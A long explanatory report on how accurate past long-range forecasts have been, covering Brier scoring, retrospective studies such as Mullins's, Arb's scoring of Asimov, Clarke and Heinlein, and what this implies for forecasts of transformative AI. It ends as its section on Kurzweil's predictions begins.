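# What the record of long-range forecasts implies for forecasting transformative AI

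## The question, and how forecasts are scored

A long-range forecast is a forecast about a date ten or more years after the forecaster makes it. Governments, think tanks and individual writers have published such forecasts for most of a century, on subjects from population growth to the exploration of Mars, and researchers have since checked some of them. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) now publish dates by which they expect it to change the world as deeply as the industrial revolution did, and probabilities that it will end in catastrophe. Nobody can check those forecasts yet, so the record of older ones is the closest available test of whether to believe them.

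Some people conclude that past attempts to see decades ahead mostly failed, so predicted dates for transformative AI and estimates of its risks deserve little trust. The economist Tyler Cowen has pressed the point by asking, "how good were past thinkers at predicting the future?" Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) quotes Cowen and explains the reasoning. Even if nobody can find the flaw in an argument about the far future, perhaps nobody can say anything meaningful about the far future, and effort should go to reducing suffering today. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), looked at the record and thought it tolerable. On that reading, AI forecasts that are merely as good as the old ones still earn some trust, and the stakes are high enough for some trust to justify far more attention to the subject.

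Both conclusions rest on two judgements: how well the old forecasters did, and how closely a forecast about AI resembles theirs.

### What the forecasts are about

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) gives this rough definition and a more detailed one, which any of three developments would meet. The first is AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that then drives a transition of that size. The second is AI that could do the tasks that, as of 2016, accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of all wages, for about what human workers cost. The third is a technology that consists of AI, such as automated surveillance or autonomous weapons, and becomes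 the main driver of such a transition.

The comparison with the industrial revolution is meant literally. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes caused by the Black Death or the two world wars. "Transformative AI" is also a looser term than "artificial general intelligence", a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, because an AI that lacks many human abilities could still transform the world through a few. Forecasters often pick one of these related targets, so two of them can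 publish different dates without disagreeing.

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. Karnofsky's 2016 essay gives one point on such a distribution, a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. A full timeline gives the probability of arrival by each year. The date people usually quote is the median, the year by which that probability reaches one half.

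Long-range forecasts are conventionally those that look at least ten years ahead, though the EA Forum's entry on *Long-range forecasting* notes that there is no generally accepted definition. The best way to find out whether long-range forecasting works would be to run experiments on many forecasts and methods, but Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that the results would take at least ten years. The evidence therefore consists largely of forecasts that people made decades ago for other purposes, with no plan to score them.

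A capability forecast concerns what a technology will be able to do, while an adoption forecast concerns how widely people will use it and with what effects. For example, "By 2000 a telephone will carry live pictures" is a capability forecast, and "By 2000 most families will talk by video" is an adoption forecast. The second can fail because of cost or habit even if the first came true long before. Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI is about effects on the world, while much of his detailed definition is about what AI systems could do if people chose to use them. An AI might therefore meet the detailed definition some years before the world looked any different, so if a forecaster doesn't say which definition applies, the forecast date is ambiguous by those years.

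### Hit rate, calibration and the Brier score

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that turn out correct. It suits predictions written in prose without probabilities, but it ignores how confident the forecaster was. Muehlhauser gives the example of a forecaster who gets half of a set of predictions right, which is a good result if they claimed 50% confidence in each and a poor one if they claimed 90%.

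Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% occur.

The Brier score puts the forecaster's confidence and the outcome into one number. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

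(*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average of these scores, and lower is better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Scores range from 0, for being certain and right every time, to 1, for being certain and wrong every time. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, and *ForecastBench* (2024), a standing test of how well AI models forecast, treats that score as the mark of an uninformed guess.

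Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score for the US Weather Bureau, on a scale that runs to 2 because it counts "rain" and "no rain" separately. The aim was to stop forecasters from gaming the marking system by announcing something other than what they believed. A little algebra shows why it works. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p*. The score to expect is

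*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the announcement, and the one before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe, and a worse one by claiming more certainty than they have.

The same formula also applies to past forecasts whose outcomes are known. For example, suppose a forecaster made 100 claims about the year 2000 and 45 came true, a hit rate of 45%. If the forecaster gave each claim a 90% probability, each hit adds 0.01 to the total and each miss adds 0.81. The total is 45 and the average is 0.45, which equals the hit rate only by coincidence. If the forecaster gave each claim 50%, every claim scores 0.25, so the average is also 0.25.

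| Confidence in every claim | Claims that came true | Gap in calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 45 points | 0.45 |
| 70% | 45% | 25 points | 0.31 |
| 50% | 45% | 5 points | 0.25 |
| 45% | 45% | none | 0.2475 |

The forecaster in the top row scored far worse than someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time. The forecaster in the third row had the same hit rate but was close to calibrated. If the old text gives no probabilities, a scorer must guess which row applies. Karnofsky thinks critics of futurism often confuse overconfidence with poor prediction, when past writers may have been badly overconfident and still have made interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

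The confusion can also run the other way. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives the example of a forecaster who says 51% for everything that later happens and 49% for everything that does not. This forecaster is on the right side of 50% every time, but has a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

Calibration alone can also mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a conclave in which 100 cardinals elect one of themselves pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is more useful but worse calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won where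 the forecast implied one in ten. The Brier score correctly favors the second forecaster, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform guess, though the margin is small.

### Why difficulty matters

The forecaster in the third row of the table has a Brier score of 0.25, which a person with no information would get by giving every claim a 50% chance. Whether the forecaster knew anything depends on how likely the claims seemed at the time. If a sensible person would have given each claim a 5% chance, that person would have scored about 0.41 on the same list, and the forecaster did much better by taking seriously things that others dismissed. If a sensible person would have given each claim a 50% chance, the forecaster added nothing. The forecaster's hit rate and calibration are the same in both cases.

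So a score needs a comparison, and the simplest comes from the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Brier's paper works through ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30% every time, which would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095, and the difference is the evidence of skill.

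Without such a comparison, anyone can build a good record by answering easy questions. Muehlhauser's example is the prediction that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. Rare events also make a good Brier score easier to get. Someone who knows only that a kind of event happens 5% of the time, and forecasts 5% each time, can expect a score of about 0.05, while someone who forecasts 50% for each coin flip can expect 0.25. A low score on a list of unlikely disasters is therefore not evidence of insight.

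Researchers can estimate a question's difficulty in several ways. They can poll ordinary educated people on the same questions when the forecasts are made, or check how well a straight-line continuation of the existing trend would have done. Where a question has a fixed list of answers, they can calculate the score of a random guess, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock compares to a chimpanzee throwing darts. It will be right half the time on a question with two answers and a third of the time on one with three. *ForecastBench* has used a difficulty-adjusted score, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), that estimates each question's difficulty from the results of all the methods that tried it and gives more credit for doing well on the hard ones.

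All of these methods work best when planned in advance. An old prediction that cities will have moving pavements, for example, comes with no list of alternatives, no poll from the same year and no rival forecasters. Karnofsky concedes that such predictions have no clear numerical benchmark, and that readers have to judge how hard they were.

### What to compare AI with

An AI timeline is even harder to score, because it concerns an event that will happen at most once. If Karnofsky had said exactly 10% by 2036, the forecast would score 0.01 if transformative AI had not arrived by then and 0.81 if it had, and neither score would show whether 10% was the right number. Judging the forecast before 2036 requires looking at other cases.

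A reference class is the set of past cases used to judge a new one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the idea with car insurance in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, and narrows the class as it learns the driver's age or type of car. The choice of class makes a modest difference in car insurance but can make a large one in politics. They quote Tetlock on the prospect, in 2015, of Greece leaving the euro: no country had ever done so, but one could count it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each class has its own base rate.

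A reference class for transformative AI can consist of events, such as past economic revolutions or extinctions, or of forecasts, such as every prediction that a new technology would soon remake society. The choice of class can outweigh everything else in the forecast. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried a range of reference classes for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070, and got starting estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

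### Three positions

The people who argue over the record fall roughly into three camps, though some belong to more than one.

The first view is that the record should make us deeply humble, because human affairs are too complex for anyone to see decades ahead, and putting a number on a guess doesn't make it more reliable. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen writes of "radical uncertainty" and treats disaster from AI as a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide governments.

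Others give some credit to trend extrapolation, which means forecasting a measured quantity by continuing its past rate of change. They distinguish this from sweeping descriptions of life in the future, and think a quantity with a long, steady history can support a forecast, including one about AI. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advises forecasters to follow trends in many of the inputs to innovation and to give wide ranges for their dates.

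The remaining camp answers that AI differs from the technologies in the record. Aircraft do not do research, but AI that could do the work of scientists might speed up the development of other technologies, as Karnofsky suggested in 2016. This difference does not necessarily support forecasts of early dates or high risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call extinction from AI "an event like no other" and infer that its probability cannot be estimated from past frequencies.

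### The cases

This report starts with the oldest material, first studies that scored large numbers of forecasts at once and then the forecasts of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Readers have drawn different conclusions from the writers' hit rates. The report then covers a dispute over whether AI belongs with computing or with physical technology, followed by probability forecasts that had decades to prove right or wrong.

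The later forecasts are about AI. Some derive a date for human-level AI from the growth of computing power, and others come from surveys of AI researchers. Superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments that mostly asked about the next year or so, have also made estimates that can be compared with those of AI experts. Two scenarios, *What 2026 Looks Like* and *AI 2027*, are specific enough to check against events. The last cases concern the gap between what AI can do and how people use it, estimates of catastrophic risk, and whether great uncertainty about a date is a reason to expect a late one.

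## Large retrospective scorings and why they settle little

Several research teams have each collected dozens or hundreds of old forecasts and checked them against what happened. For forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead, their accuracy figures range from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in which forecasts they collected and what they counted as correct.

### Forecasts of technology

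The US Defense Department paid for one of the largest of these projects to learn which forecasting methods to trust. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy later renamed Bryce, collected technology predictions from published documents and checked whether and when each event happened. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported on a first round of 310 forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a prediction made in 1990 about 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003.

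Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report Fye and colleagues' results by forecast length. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Fye and colleagues had dropped forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% covers only forecasts 10 to 20 years ahead. They also tested nine features of the forecasts, such as the technology's maturity and the publication type. Only the forecasting method and the number of years ahead made a statistically significant difference.

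Carie Mullins, a co-author, enlarged the sample in a 2012 report. According to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team went through 300 documents, extracted 2,279 forecasts and verified 1,055. Short-term forecasts again did best, and forecasts based on numerical trends beat those based on opinion. Experts' one advantage in the published article was that more of the events they named eventually happened, even if at the wrong time.

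Kott and Perconti, who worked for the US Army, got a much higher figure from forecasts that looked 20 to 30 years ahead. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare in 2020, and took 81 statements about ground-combat technology from five sources, one of them a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A technology counted as having arrived if anyone, in any country, had qualified a finished system through tests, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

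That rule tests only whether a technology exists, not whether armies use it, and it ignores technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call such an omission just as serious as a wrong prediction. Their figure also depends on the definition of success. Of the statements, 81% were at least half true and 89% pointed to a line of research still worth pursuing. Some of the forecasters were Army officers planning for the Army, which may have helped their forecasts come true.

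Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) scored a forecast after 30 years, which few people have done. The forecast came from a 1981 Delphi exercise, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers before revising their own. The panel produced 18 statements about the future of mental health care, predicting nine developments that would happen and nine that would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 (72%) had proved right. Someone flipping a coin for each statement would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the panel probably had some skill, but 18 statements on one subject are little basis for broader conclusions. Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* found that the forecasts from a 1969 Delphi exercise were over-optimistic. Kreling went back to the contributors and reported that many of them had become thoroughly disillusioned with it.

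Karnofsky cites two overall accuracy rates from this literature, 76% and 37%, and notes that he had read only the abstracts. The 76% comes from Kott and Perconti, and the 37% almost certainly comes from Fye and colleagues, since no other study in Muehlhauser's 2019 review has a total that fits. If so, the 37% mostly measures the accuracy of short-range forecasts. Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38% or 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones, which average out to 37% only if about 6% of the forecasts looked beyond ten years.

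### The study Open Philanthropy commissioned

Muehlhauser found these studies hard to learn from, so he commissioned Mullins to do another, on forecasts of ten years or more about subjects from population to energy. They registered the plan in advance, which limits researchers' freedom to change their methods after seeing the results. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covers 769 forecasts extracted from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *Limits to Growth* and the first report of the UN's climate panel. The team could verify 435 of the forecasts, and 152 of those (35%) succeeded under the 30% rule.

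That is more than twice the 14% from the earlier project, though the same firm applied the same rule in both. The technology forecasts alone scored 37%, so the wider range of subjects does not explain the gap. The choice of documents might explain it. In the notes Open Philanthropy published with the review, Muehlhauser writes that he favored authors who put substantial effort into their forecasts and wrote for a serious audience.

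Mullins compared the results with a random guess and reported that forecasts 10, 11 to 20 and more than 20 years ahead were about equally accurate. But a random guess is more likely to be right on a longer forecast, because the window for a correct answer is wider. Mullins assumed that the guesser picks a date at random and that the event is equally likely to occur in any of 59 years. A ten-year forecast counts as correct within three years either side of the forecast year, a seven-year window, so a guess succeeds 7 times in 59, or 12%. A 30-year forecast has a 19-year window, so a guess succeeds 32% of the time.

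| Years ahead | Forecasts verified | Succeeded | A random guess would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 | 128 | 33% | 13–22% |
| 21–36 | 260 | 36% | 23–38% |

The hit rate stays level because the window for a correct forecast widens as forecasters look further ahead. The ten-year forecasters did nearly three times as well as the guess, while those who looked furthest ahead did only slightly better than it or no better. The guess is a crude baseline, and Muehlhauser doesn't find it convincing, but the report bases its claim that forecasting works on it.

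The report's first finding, that every method beats an uninformed guess, does not follow from its test. Mullins checked whether any method did significantly *worse* than the average guess, which succeeds 21% of the time, and treated the lack of such a result as proof that all of them did better. Trend analysis, models and scenarios clearly beat 21%, but forecasts from expert panels succeeded 17% of the time.

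The experts also lost their one advantage. In the statistical sample, only 19 of their 58 forecasts came true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts based on quantitative trends.

Muehlhauser also objected that Mullins scored every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, NASA forecast the layout of its deep-space antennas in 1985, and Mullins marked the forecast wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, but Mullins marked the forecast wrong because the share had reached 55% in 1985, just outside the allowed window. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study and suggests that others could rescore its forecasts by different methods.

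### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

By 2019 Muehlhauser's main finding was that old forecasts teach little, and Muehlhauser gave seven reasons.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score as a near miss, because the actual level was about 370. But a 1964 forecast that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000 could mean one universal vaccine, widespread vaccination against several common diseases, or a single vaccine against several germs. Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming judges in advance. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "low-energy nuclear reactions" named two people to decide whether the evidence was convincing, and three physicists to settle any disagreement. Judges appointed now to score the 1964 forecast could not be sure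 what its author meant.

Precise forecasts can also be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the actual figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Other forecasts in the set were about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer existed by the forecast date.

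The third obstacle is that forecasters rarely say how confident they are, and when they do, they use words such as "possibly" or "likely" that different readers take to mean very different odds. In an example Muehlhauser takes from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in 1961 that the Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance", and the man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Scorers often discard what little the old texts say about confidence. Mullins read "likely" and "probably" as "will", and threw out "may" and "could". Kott and Perconti turned conditional forecasts into unconditional ones. Their data therefore cannot show whether the forecasters were overconfident, which is what a reader of AI timelines most needs to know.

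The fourth obstacle is the lack of a baseline, which Mullins tried to supply after the fact with the 59-year window.

Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known long-range studies had no plan to check their forecasts, and as far as he could tell neither the forecasters nor their funders ever did. Many professional futurists aim for something other than accuracy. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) describes a project, paid for by 18 large organizations, that imagined the year 2025. The clients insisted on a best guess, but the purpose was to make them think differently about science and technology.

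The sixth obstacle makes it hard to learn from such studies which method to use, which is the advice people most want from them. Nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random, so a difference between methods may be a difference in subject, date or care. In Mullins's data, forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and expert forecasts 16%, before outliers were removed. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation. The trend forecasts came from three documents, with success rates of 68% for a NASA study of space, 43% for UN projections of city populations and 20% for UN projections of agriculture. The gap between the best and worst trend documents is wider than the gap between trends and experts. This weakens the case for trend-based AI forecasts but does not refute it, because trend methods also came out ahead in the larger 2012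 sample.

The last obstacle is whether past forecasts are relevant to present ones. Muehlhauser wanted to know how far to trust his own colleagues' forecasts about grants. Unlike most earlier forecasters, many of them had trained in calibration and knew to start from a base rate. But they wrote their questions quickly, often had no base rate to start from, and sometimes asked about events that had never happened. Forecasts of AI timelines share the last two problems.

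### Which forecasts get scored

Scorers must first choose which forecasts to include. Many are unavailable because futurists often write for clients who keep the results private. Mullins's team lacked the time or reliable information to verify 326 of the 761 forecasts it judged clear enough to check, and nobody knows whether those would have scored better or worse. Kott and Perconti left out works whose predictions were too broad to score, and Mullins's team dropped the Brundtland report because it only cited other people's forecasts.

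The choice of authors matters more. Cowen warned against selecting people who became famous for getting some big things right, and a scorer who starts from well-known names risks doing that. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid hand-picking them. That guards against the scorer's own preferences, but some futurists may be on the list because they were right. Muehlhauser instead looked for careful authors who showed some awareness of how hard forecasting is, so Mullins's 35% applies to unusually conscientious forecasters. Muehlhauser already knew how the century had turned out when he judged them, but he chose after only a quick skim, which probably limited the effect of hindsight.

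A scorer with different tastes could honestly pick the opposite set and get the opposite result. That may be part of why the same firm got 14% and 35%.

### Two inferences that outrun the evidence

Someone who distrusts AI timelines can cite the 14%, which shows that few of those forecasters got the date right but not that they knew nothing. Of the 78 trend forecasts in Mullins's sample, 38 came true on time and 14 more came true at another date. For a government deciding whether to prepare for transformative AI, a forecast that gets the event right but misses the date by 15 years is very different from one that never comes true. The score may also be low because the questions were hard.

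Nobody knows how much foresight Kott and Perconti's 76% represents, because nobody knows how many of their 81 technologies were already in development in the 1990s. Their scientists also judged the forecasts in or before 2018, at least two years early. Those who trust long-range forecasts can still cite the figure, as Kott and Perconti do when they conclude that "the long-term future of technology is not unknowable".

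The evidence is too weak to change a careful person's beliefs much, but it does count against narrow, confident forecasts. A forecaster who is 90% sure that transformative AI will arrive between two nearby dates needs some reason to think that forecasts like this come true 90% of the time, and these studies provide none. The same goes for someone who is 99% sure that it will not arrive within 30 years. That is also a very confident long-range forecast, although people who make it often see themselves as declining to forecast.

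### Since 2019

In 2019, Muehlhauser knew of no study that scored a large and varied collection of forecasts of ten years or more and avoided these obstacles. As of 2026, nobody has published one that avoids all seven. Tetlock's political forecasts, which came with probabilities and fixed answers, probably come closest. The results for the longer ones appeared in 2023.

Economists have avoided several of these obstacles by forecasting only a few kinds of quantity. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, ran statistical models on historical data from many countries as if forecasting at the time, up to 50 years ahead. They gave each forecast a range that should contain the true figure 68% of the time. For growth in GDP per person, inflation and productivity growth, the ranges from several models did so about 68% of the time in the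 median country. This is good evidence that forecasts of a quantity with a long, steady history can have well-calibrated ranges over decades, and it supports people who rely on trends. But a range can be right 68% of the time by being wide, and the study included no human forecasters. Muehlhauser had deliberately excluded studies limited to a few economic indicators. The result applies to AI only to the extent that AI progress can be reduced to a quantity with a long, steady history.

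Other people are building the record that Muehlhauser wanted. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel. Brooks (2019), in *Predictions scorecard*, scored them for the first time and promised to score them every year until 2050. His predictions have dates and a plan for checking them, which the old forecasts lacked, but he is only one forecaster and he scores his own work.

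AI may also reduce the work of scoring. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave a language model an old newspaper article by Isaac Asimov and asked it to find and grade the predictions. Human readers had found 14 predictions, and the model found 15. Ten of the 14 matched a prediction the model found, and 7 of those 10 received the same grade. Models that do this reliably could score thousands of documents instead of 16, which would reduce the problem of selection. They could not supply the probabilities that the forecasters left out, and Spicer considers a Brier score inappropriate for such texts.

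## Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein: the same hit rates read two ways

Muehlhauser's review did not settle Tyler Cowen's question about how well past thinkers had predicted the future, so in 2022 Holden Karnofsky tried something simpler and commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score three authors' predictions. He wanted people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, had thought reasonably hard about them, and had not become famous for being right. He remembered that mid-century science fiction had a "Big Three", looked up who they were, and got Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Because they are famous for their stories, Arb scored only their non-fiction.

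This kept Karnofsky from choosing writers for their accuracy, but readers may have already done so. One commenter on his essay suggested that science fiction becomes classic only decades later, and that stories whose futures look silly by then are forgotten. Another pointed out that Asimov wrote a great deal of popular science and often discussed the future on television. The three may therefore be better forecasters than the average amateur.

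### How Arb scored them

Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. It searched them with text patterns and by hand for anything that looked like a prediction, and hired contractors to help with the scoring. Spicer, who later tried to automate the method, estimates that the work took eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. The wide search was meant to catch predictions that failed, which people are less likely to share. Vice remarked of a famous 1964 essay by Asimov that people choose old predictions that resonate with them, and would still have shared the essay if they had been talking about algae bars instead of Google's cars.

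The scorers marked each prediction as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also noted whether it concerned technology alone, technology and the economy, or technology and culture, and dropped predictions that had nothing to do with technology. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed that their time horizon matched the average for the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky's tables cover only predictions with a horizon of at least 30 years.

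Arb graded the difficulty of each prediction from 1 to 5. A 1 was already common knowledge when the author wrote it, a 2 was the consensus of experts, and a 3 was speculative but in line with existing trends. A 4 went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and a 5 had no trend behind it. The scorers judged difficulty decades later, knowing what had happened, so hindsight may have made some hits look easier than they were.

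| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, all | Hit rate, technology alone | Hit rate, technology with economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |

These hit rates leave out the ambiguous cases. The last column comes from subtracting the technology-only counts from the totals, and it shows that all three writers did worse when a prediction depended on what people would buy or how they would live. *Scientific American*'s *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* reached a similar view of his essay, with a subheading saying that the technology was relatively easy to foresee and "Human nature wasn't". Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so the lower figures are more relevant to forecasting it, and the higher figures are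 more relevant to forecasting what AI systems will be able to do.

Asimov's good reputation in the study comes from his specific predictions. Writing in 1964 about 2014, he said that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, that a manned expedition would be in preparation, and that people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two in the air. Leech, who ran the study at Arb with Misha Yagudin, recalls often smirking at a claim and then realising that it had come true under a different name.

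Asimov also took more risks than the others. Arb gave 28 of Asimov's 66 predictions a difficulty of 4 or 5, and Asimov got 10 of those right and 11 wrong. Clarke also had 28 difficult predictions, but out of 325, so more than nine in ten of his claims went no further than existing trends. Heinlein got only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions right, and one more was ambiguous. Many of his correct predictions were that something would not happen, such as the invention of time travel. He also predicted in one text that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

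### From the writers to AI

Karnofsky thinks Asimov looks quite impressive, Heinlein looks unserious, and Clarke is hard to judge but fairly solid. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concludes that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Karnofsky then argues that the three writers got a third to a half of their long-range predictions right even though they were guessing casually, with no probabilities, little argument and no apparent effort to gather evidence. Forecasters of transformative AI, he says, have done far more. They have surveyed hundreds of AI researchers, and Open Philanthropy's staff have spent thousands of hours on reports that set out arguments and counterarguments. The reports' authors have generally trained in calibration and state probabilities. Karnofsky thinks this extra work probably improves the forecasts. But even if they are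 only as good as the writers' guesses, he thinks that is enough to take seriously the idea that this century could be the most important in history.

Karnofsky thinks readers should take the idea seriously even if they can't tell whether the AI forecasts are "Asimov-ish", with about a 50% hit rate on hard questions, or "Heinlein-ish" and close to worthless. Heinlein's rate on difficult predictions was 6%, so a reader who thought the two equally likely would expect about 28% of such forecasts to come true. A 28% chance of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would deserve a great deal of preparation. But nearly all of that 28% comes from the chance that the forecasts are as good as Asimov's. Heinlein's record alone could not support the argument, since people who make enough bold claims will get one in 17 right by luck.

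### What a stricter count does to the rates

Luu, a software engineer, published an essay on futurists later in 2022 and came to nearly the opposite view, in part because he thinks Karnofsky's hit rates are too high. Karnofsky divided the number of right predictions by the total of right and wrong ones, leaving out near misses. Luu also leaves out predictions that are too ambiguous to judge, but counts near misses as wrong.

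Arb put truly ambiguous predictions and near misses in one category, so applying Luu's rule exactly would require going back to the texts. The rule's effect can range from leaving Karnofsky's rates unchanged, if every case in the category was truly ambiguous, to counting all of them as wrong, if every one was a near miss.

| Writer | All predictions, ambiguous left out | All predictions, ambiguous as wrong | Technology alone, ambiguous left out | Technology alone, ambiguous as wrong |
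|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 51% | 43% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 41% | 35% |

On the full set, the choice lowers Asimov's hit rate by at most nine percentage points and the others' by less. It matters much more for Asimov's 73% on technology, the most favorable figure in the study, which is based on 11 right predictions, 4 wrong ones and 8 that Arb could not classify as either.

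Luu's second complaint is that some of the predictions scored as right don't deserve credit. Arb marked one writer's series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable as unambiguously right, but Luu does not consider them a prediction because no outcome could have made them false. Luu would also exclude claims that something "may well" happen, and objects to giving credit for predicting that an existing trend will grow somewhat, such as one writer's claim that the effects of pollution would become more apparent.

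Arb's own file on Clarke supports the complaint. Clarke wrote in 1986 that, with the military paying for robots, "we should start worrying about a higher level of values". Arb marked this right, although the scorer's note beside it reads "almost too vague to mean anything". The 325 predictions also amount to far fewer than 325 independent tests. Most of Clarke's dated predictions come from a single 1986 book about life in 2019. One sentence in it, about the jobs that the descendants of factory robots would do, became at least five entries, and Arb marked four of them right.

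Errors in the file go against Clarke too. The 1986 book imagines scenes from daily life, and Arb counted a passing remark that a character had begun "antideath hormone therapy" at 92 as a miss. Arb also marked as wrong a statement that computers able to write programs would come to market and force thousands of programmers to retrain. That had not happened by 2019, but software that writes programs was on sale within a few years, so a forecaster would call the prediction too early rather than fanciful.

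Arb offered five dollars for each spreadsheet cell it had to correct, and readers found mistakes in both directions. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, one reader noticed that Arb had given Heinlein credit for predicting that a continent-wide "electronic brain" would control all aircraft. The study's data collector agreed this was wrong, changed the entry to ambiguous and paid the reader. The same reader thought Heinlein deserved credit for writing in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The collector refused because the passage is about sending an elderly aunt to live on the Moon.

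Nobody has published a full rescoring by Luu's rules. Arb marked 171 of the three writers' 458 predictions right, a rate of 37% if ambiguous cases count as misses. To bring that rate down to 10%, a strict scorer would have to throw out 139 of the 171 hits, about four in five, as too vague to count. Luu says that the three stay well ahead of the futurists in his own essay when near misses count as misses, but does not say how they would compare if the vague hits were also thrown out.

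### Kurzweil under three scorers

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who published long lists of dated predictions in 1999, is the only forecaster both sides discuss. His supporters credit him with 86% accuracy. Karnofsky relied on two assessments by Stuart Armstrong, the first covering Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and the second his predictions for 2019. In both, volunteers rated each prediction on a five-point scale from true to false.

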